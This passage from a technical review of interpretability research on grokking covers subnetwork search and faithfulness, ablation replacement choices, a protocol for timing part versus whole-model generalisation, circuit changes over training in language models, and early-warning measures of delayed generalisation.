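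Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed that such a search can find an accurate subnetwork even among random weights. They used edge-popup, the algorithm that Minegishi and colleagues later applied to memorising networks. In a large image network, it found a subnetwork that correctly classified 73.3% of images from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. A smaller network with trained weights had the same accuracy.

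The search works because there are so many subnetworks. If each one has a tiny chance q of performing well, the chance that none of S subnetworks does is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. The number of possible subnetworks is largest when the mask keeps half the weights. On a smaller image task, the best results came from masks that kept 30 to 70% of the weights.

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) fit masks to a language model's own predictions instead of the true labels. Before grokking, this would not change the search on the training questions, because the network's predictions there match the true labels. On unseen questions, its predictions are mostly wrong, so the search would look for the part that causes the errors.

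A more useful control is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same design and on one trained with random labels. If the search finds an equally accurate part in either, finding one in the original network is not evidence that training built the rule. Restricting the search also helps, because keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron, for example, allows far fewer choices than a free mask over all the weights.

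### Why a correct part can fail a standard test

Researchers who study circuits in language models often look for a part that reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures this property, called faithfulness, as

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a score such as accuracy, M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1.

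Faithfulness is the wrong test of whether a part computes correctly before the whole model does. Suppose that before grokking, the full model answers 2% of unseen questions correctly, the part answers 95%, and a model with everything replaced answers 1%. The faithfulness is then (95 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 94. The part is a poor copy of the full model because it correctly answers many questions that the model gets wrong.

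T_part depends on sufficiency, which Bayat Makou and colleagues measure as the circuit's own accuracy on the task. They also measure necessity, which is how far accuracy falls when they remove the circuit. On training questions, where the part and the full model should agree, faithfulness and necessity can help show whether the network relies on the part. Before grokking, only sufficiency can show that the part is correct on unseen questions.

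### What replaces the rest of the network

To test a part, a researcher replaces the output of each removed component, usually with zero, the component's average output, or its output on another question (resampling). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since nothing makes it a neutral output for a component.

Whether the part passes can depend on what replaces the output of the removed components. Suppose the correct answer is 17, and the part alone gives it a logit 2 higher than that of 45. The removed components raise the logit of 45 by between 0 and 6, with an average of 3. Replacing their output with zero leaves 17 ahead by 2, so the part passes, but replacing it with its average puts 45 ahead by 1, so the part fails. With resampling, the result depends on which other question supplies the replacement value.

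Yu and colleagues prefer zero because the other replacements can leave traces of the original input. Other researchers had found circuits by replacing components' outputs with values from other inputs. When Yu and colleagues tested those circuits using zero instead, accuracy fell to near chance. However, *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that faithfulness varied more with zero than with averages, and that a high score could reflect the removal of interfering components. Researchers studying grokking often want to remove interference, but the result then shows what the part can do without the rest of the network.

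Replacing internal values with averages also has drawbacks. Among other objections, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that it can push a model outside its normal range of internal values and remove variation that the model needs. The paper still uses averages, and reports that they lead to much more complete circuits than using values from other inputs.

Trying several replacements can show whether a conclusion depends on the one chosen. When Nanda and colleagues removed a connection that bypasses their transformer's neurons, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ if they replaced its value with zero, and to 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ if they used the average. Neither replacement changed accuracy, so the finding that the model stays accurate without the connection didn't depend on which one they used.

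In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the order depended on how the part was picked out. They tested whether connections found using only rare words, or only common ones, helped most on the kind of words used to find them. With resampling ablation, this advantage was small but statistically significant in all five models. With mean ablation, it was not significant in any model. With zero ablation, it nearly vanished, but the larger models also performed close to chance.

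They also found that results depended on which connections the test kept. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one selected connection. In their experiments, doing this for the connections common to all conditions raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A part tested this way could pass an accuracy threshold much earlier in training.

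### Where the threshold lies

A low threshold makes leaks more damaging. With σ = 4 and five frequencies, the lookup table above would pass a 70% threshold at T_fit but fail a 90% one. With the 70% threshold, the part-first order would appear in a network that had learned no rule.

Reporting several thresholds makes this visible. For measures that change before grokking, *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) reports the lead at 70, 80 and 90% of the way through the change. Its twelve runs cover three arithmetic tasks with four random starts each. It also counts the runs that never reached 90%, since leaving them out would bias the average lead.

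The gap between saved copies also limits precision. Balcells analysed copies saved 100 epochs apart, which can't establish an order if the two times differ by less than that. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* used copies saved 20 updates apart.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A study designed to compare T_part with T_full could avoid most of these problems as follows.

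1. **Fix the part in advance.** Before training, write down either the part itself or the rule for choosing it, such as "the strongest wave in each neuron of the copy under test". The rule may use the training pairs and the current weights, but not the finished network. The plan should also specify the replacement values, the thresholds and the spacing of saved copies.

2. **Use the same unseen examples for both times.** The part and the full model should answer the same held-out questions and face the same threshold. No training pair should enter an average that affects the score. If choosing the part requires extra labelled questions, they should come from a separate set, as in the experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues.

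3. **Compare the part with random parts of equal size.** Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit did better. If the researcher has picked the best of many candidates, the comparison needs the same advantage. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) provides this by repeating the entire selection procedure under the assumption that the labels within each pair are interchangeable. Running the procedure on an untrained network would also show how much of the result comes from the search.

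4. **Repeat the experiment from several random starts.** Each run gives its own difference between T_part and T_full, and the report should include runs in which either never passes. When comparing training methods, researchers can reduce chance differences by giving both the same starting weights and training questions, as in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. That study used three random starts for most results, which is few for estimating how often an order occurs.

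5. **Intervene on the part during training.** If the full model's generalisation depends on the part, damaging the part during the delay should postpone T_full more than equally large damage elsewhere does. Strengthening it should bring T_full forward. Jeong and colleagues made a comparison of the second kind when they rotated embeddings towards the target subspace or a random one.

The whole procedure also needs to be tested on networks where the answer is known. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed that six of the networks used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference in those six. A test for the order of generalisation could use a lookup table, in which the procedure should never find a correct part, and a model like Gning and Dohmatob's, in which the core term is right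 from the start.

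## What does a training history reveal about a trained model's structure?

Accuracy curves alone support few conclusions about what a trained network contains, even when they show that it generalised late or that one of its parts became correct early. Nanda and colleagues' transformers added by rotation whether they generalised after a long delay or, with more training data, immediately. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, two training methods gave similar test accuracy but spread the algorithm over very different numbers of neurons. Accuracy curves would not have shown the shared algorithm in the first case or the difference in size in the second.

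A network that has generalised may later lose that ability. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits and modular addition far beyond the usual stopping point, and generalisation eventually collapsed. Several common measures, including weight size and the sparsity of neuron activity, had tracked the earlier grokking but did not reveal the collapse.

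Records of individual parts are more informative, although they can also mislead.

### Which frequencies survive?

Before training, a network's random embeddings contain every wave frequency at roughly similar strength. After it has learned modular addition, only a few frequencies remain. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested whether the starting values determine which ones. Their networks represented each number with 128 values and had two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They measured the strength of frequency k as the squared size of

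F_k = Σ e^(−2πikn/p) E_n

where E_n is the list of values for number n, p is the modulus, i is the square root of −1, and the sum runs over all the numbers.

Fifty networks were trained from each of ten random starting embeddings, with varying training sets and starting weights in the other layers. Three to five frequencies usually survived. The share of runs in which a frequency survived had a correlation of 0.85 with the frequency's initial strength.

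They then edited the starting embeddings to make a single frequency stronger or weaker. That frequency survived in nearly every run when it was much stronger than the others, and rarely when it was much weaker. Initial strength is therefore a cause of survival, not only correlated with it.

Early growth also matters. A simple classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and its rate of change at step 4 separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But most frequencies disappear. Ding and colleagues used a modulus of 59 in a related experiment, which gives 29 frequencies. If three to five survive, predicting that all 29 will disappear is correct for 83 to 90% of them. The classifier's accuracy is impressive only if its data contained a much larger share of survivors.

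Another experiment showed that a frequency can start weak and still survive training. The researchers built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing at the others. The stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the others. Whether a frequency survives also depends on the rest of the network's solution. A trained network could not do the task with only one frequency left. The loss was still considerable with two and close to zero with three. More frequencies survived when the modulus or the embeddings were larger, and fewer when weight decay was stronger.

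The frequencies' strengths over a whole run closely followed a set of linear equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the current strengths of all the frequencies. But the researchers fitted these equations to runs they had already recorded, so the close fit is not evidence that the equations could predict a new run.

### Changing weight decay for a short time

Measurements of a saved copy describe the network at that moment, but not how it would respond to a change. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, measured the response directly:

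1. Train a network normally until it generalises. From the point at which it fits its training set, save its complete state every 25 epochs.
2. Start ten new branches from each saved state. In each branch, raise or lower the weight decay by between 0.05 and 0.25 for 500 epochs, then restore it. This temporary change is called a pulse.
3. Continue training each branch and record how much earlier or later it generalises than the original run.

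In the main task, the network had to determine whether two numbers between 0 and 47 were both even or both odd. The researchers also used sparse parity and addition modulo 67. Altogether, they trained 239,260 branches from 70 original runs. The normal weight decay was 5, so even the largest pulse changed it by only 5%.

One network fitted its training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Brief pulses that raised or lowered weight decay changed when it generalised, but for pulses that began before about epoch 5,000, the effect had no consistent relation to the size of the change. A large increase in weight decay could have less effect than a small one, or the opposite effect. For pulses that began from about epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, larger increases made the network generalise earlier and larger decreases made it generalise later. This pattern appeared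 while test accuracy was still at chance. The same transition occurred in the other runs and tasks, though at different times.

A gradual fall in the size of the weights can't explain the ordering, because on the main task their overall size stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau while the ordering developed.

Lin and Wang also tested whether the pulses led to different solutions. They took the weights of a branch and of the original run when each first reached 95% test accuracy, and blended them in 51 different proportions. When the pulse came early, the blends often had a much higher test loss than either network, so an early pulse could send training to a solution separated from the original by a barrier of high loss. When the pulse came late, this barrier nearly vanished, and the pulse mainly sped training up or slowed it down. The drop in the barrier doesn't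 always coincide with the appearance of the dose ordering, because on modular addition the barriers were already low well before the ordering appeared.

The researchers compared the pulses with measures calculated from saved copies of the network from four runs of the main task. A version of Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss did. The share of the last hidden layer's activity that matched the rule rose only around the time of generalisation. The dose ordering was in place about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%.

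These two leads are not directly comparable, because test loss begins to fall before accuracy reaches 90%. The pulses can't provide a practical warning, because the effect of a pulse is known only once the branch has generalised, and the original network will often have generalised by then too. A dose ordering shows that two saved copies can look alike on standard measures and still respond differently to the same change, but it doesn't identify the neurons or frequencies that have formed.

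The restricted loss may have performed poorly only because of the parity task, since measures from saved copies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer changed thousands of epochs before it generalised. The parity runs were also unusual. Of 1,000 networks, 177 reached 95% test accuracy by the end of training, and 105 met all the requirements, which included a long plateau and a rapid rise. The researchers used the first 30 of these. For sparse parity, they used 24 out of 508. They did not screen the 16 modular addition runs, which consistently showed the pattern, so selection can't explain it there.

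### Attention heads change roles while the algorithm persists

Components of language models can exchange roles during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 saved copies of each model. The models they studied had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and they traced the circuits over 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training.

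The task they analysed in most detail is completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The fully trained models solve this in three steps. Some attention heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to direct attention away from it. Heads in a third group either copy the remaining name to the output or lower the score of the repeated one.

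In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which had helped continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer took over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues disabled the heads responsible for each step and measured the effect on the answer. They divided this by the effect of disabling every component that could have influenced the same point in the circuit. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles. This held in all four models they tested, which had 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

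A component can therefore have a different history from the algorithm it helps carry out. A head that now copies the name may have started doing so recently, even if the model has used the same three steps for most of its training. A head that was essential early in training may have no part in the finished circuit.

The test was limited because the researchers worked out the three steps from the finished model and applied their measures only to copies in which every type of head was already present. They could show that the final algorithm had been in use for a long time, but could not rule out a different algorithm before it. They also checked the algorithm's stability on only one task and in one family of models.

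Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied individual neurons as well as heads. Their models had to choose the right verb in phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet are". They followed a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten with 410 million, each from a different random start. The smaller models' median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and 91.7% at the end.

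At each stage, the researchers looked for the smallest group of neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's outputs with their averages had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with the outputs for "the key to the cabinet" had to move the preference at least halfway towards "is".

These groups generally shrank until about the middle of training, long after the models had learned the task. In the largest model, the group had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, but 41 again at step 50,000. The neurons themselves were fairly stable, since all 21 had been among the 42 and 18 of them were in the final group. But two heads passed on most of their information early in training, and a different head did so later. Knowing when the model learned agreement would not have revealed the circuit's final size or which heads it used.

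Other studies also found that an early snapshot can be a poor guide to the finished model. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many heads that summarise the task shown by a prompt's examples had started as induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. No head changed in the opposite direction. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for different questions in the same task overlapped by 44 to 67% during the first 32 billion tokens of training in the language model OLMo-2-1B. The overlap then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. However, a circuit's composition can settle early. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), the mix of head types in circuits for newly learned facts stabilised after an initial phase.

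A training history sometimes reveals structure that would otherwise be easy to miss. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a two-layer transformer with two heads that standard tests both classify as induction heads. The researchers tracked a measure of complexity, based on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights, separately for each head and type of text. On computer code, one head's curve peaked several thousand steps after the other's, and disabling each head at different stages of training supported this difference in timing. The curves also showed that the heads had specialised in different data.

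### Delayed grammar in small language models

A language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text with little repetition, so it has no separate training and held-out sets of grammar questions. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) therefore created a substitute for the two sets.

The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and were trained on web text for 2,000 steps. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The students perform" and "The student perform". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so chance accuracy was 50%.

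From each sentence, the researchers took the shortest phrase that contained the grammatical contrast and the context needed to judge it. A pair went into the exposed group if either of its phrases appeared word for word in the training text, and into the unexposed group if neither did. They defined the delay as the number of steps between the two groups reaching 80% accuracy.

| | Classical grokking | Grammar study |
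|---|---|---|
| Training material | a fixed set of questions, repeated many times | web text with little repetition |
| First group to succeed | questions with answers the network trained on | pairs with a phrase in the training text |
| Second group to succeed | held-out questions | pairs without such a phrase |
| Sign that the first group is learned | near-perfect accuracy | 80% accuracy |
| Delay | often many times longer than fitting takes | 100 to 900 steps |

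The delays in the last row come from three models with 60 million parameters, tested on five grammatical patterns. For each pattern, the delay in at least two of the models was significantly longer than in random splits of the same sizes. Saved copies were 100 steps apart, so the shortest delays are only the interval between one copy and the next.

This is much weaker evidence of memorisation than a perfect fit to a training set. The models never trained on the grammatical judgements, and they may have learned the rule from other phrases. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as exposed if it appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, so the phrase might have first appeared after the model was already getting the pair right. Phrases that occur in the training text also probably contain more common words, which could make those pairs easier, and the random splits don't rule this out.

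The choice of patterns also favoured finding a delay. The researchers started with 67 patterns and excluded those that were too easy, too hard or unsuitable for the phrase search, which left six. They then dropped one that showed no delay. The remaining five can show that such delays occur, but not how common they are.

The researchers subtracted each ungrammatical sentence's internal vector from that of its grammatical partner. After generalisation, these differences spread over more directions, whereas the weight matrices in Mehendale and Chopra's arithmetic networks compressed into fewer. The two studies measured different things, but delayed generalisation is not enough to infer that the trained model uses a compact circuit.

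### Early warnings and false alarms

Some researchers use internal measurements to trigger an alarm when a network seems about to generalise. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and generalisation. The false-alarm rate is the share of never-generalising networks that trigger the alarm. Both matter, because an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would have a long lead time but couldn't distinguish networks that will generalise from those that won't.

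Four recent measures use different signals:

- Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, compared the distances between internal vectors for different answers with the spread of the vectors for the same answer. The alarm went off when this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.
- Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updated a network on two batches of examples in both possible orders, and measured how much the resulting weights differed.
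- Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked a network's confidence in the right answers to 100 training questions. The alarm went off when a simple linear rule no longer described how this confidence was changing.
- Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the first of the two heads in an induction circuit, which marks each position with the token before it, to predict when the whole circuit would work.

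The table gives each measure's main result on one task. For Xu, the task is SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

| Study | Successful networks with an early alarm | Lead time in steps | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golwala | 8 of 8 | 950 on average | untested: every network generalised |
| Xu | 11 of 12 | 800 to 112,000 | barely tested: one network failed to generalise |
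| Wang and colleagues | 4 of 5 | median 1,068 | 6 of 12 |
| Howe | 30 of 30 | median 975 | 0 of 15 |

The lead time of Golwala's alarm depended on the amount of training data. In single runs, it was 3,400 steps with 20% of the possible questions in the training set and 500 with 30%. With 40%, the alarm came 500 steps too late. Even an early alarm did not indicate how soon the network would generalise. In five further runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7% to 99%. When Golwala reduced the learning rate tenfold at the alarm, two of three networks did not generalise within 20,000 steps.

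Xu's longest lead times came from alarms that went off very early in slow runs. The alarms don't show exactly when a network will generalise. Two SCAN networks with the same learning rate both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the measure also rose 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not generalise. The alarm requires only a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute value, so false alarms seem likely.

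The results of Wang and colleagues show the trade-off most clearly. Only four of the ten alarms in their test came from networks that later grokked, a rate of 40%, compared with 29% for all the networks tested. A more sensitive rule detected all five networks that grokked, but also gave false alarms for 11 of the 12 that did not. A stricter rule reduced the false alarms to three, but detected only two of the five. On another set of random starts, the main rule detected none of the networks that grokked.

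Howe obtained the best results by starting from a known mechanism. Howe trained 30 networks with identical settings on an artificial language with repeated sequences. For comparison, Howe also trained ten networks on a version without repetition and five with only one layer, too few for an induction circuit. None of these 15 triggered the alarm. Training loss was just as accurate for ranking the 30 successful networks by when the circuit would emerge, but it gave only about 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on 20 networks with a different width or language. It predicted the time of emergence to within 150 steps in 19 of them.

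But the first head can also form for other reasons. Howe designed a language in which the previous token was useful by itself. The head then formed in all ten networks that could not develop the full circuit. Howe eliminated these false positives by also requiring an early improvement in the network's behaviour. A part's appearance is therefore good evidence of a coming ability only if other uses for that part can be ruled out.

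The lead time also changed with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Across 80 networks, the alarm consistently came after about 84% of the time the circuit took to emerge, so Howe replaced the fixed lead with

predicted time of emergence = 1.19 × time of the alarm

A range based on this rule was right for all five networks in a new test with another learning rate.

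Howe was less successful at forecasting grokking on arithmetic tasks. No measure gave useful warnings with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Some networks that had developed the relevant structure but could not generalise produced stronger signals than networks that were about to generalise. One measure at first seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but it failed a follow-up test because it had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training method.

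Even an accurate forecast of when a circuit will appear does not show that the finished model still has it. Howe also examined public language models from three families, and in each family the first induction head formed before the model could continue repeated sequences. But in the smallest Pythia model, the strongest induction head's score later fell from 0.93 to 0.36, and the model lost part of its ability to continue these sequences.
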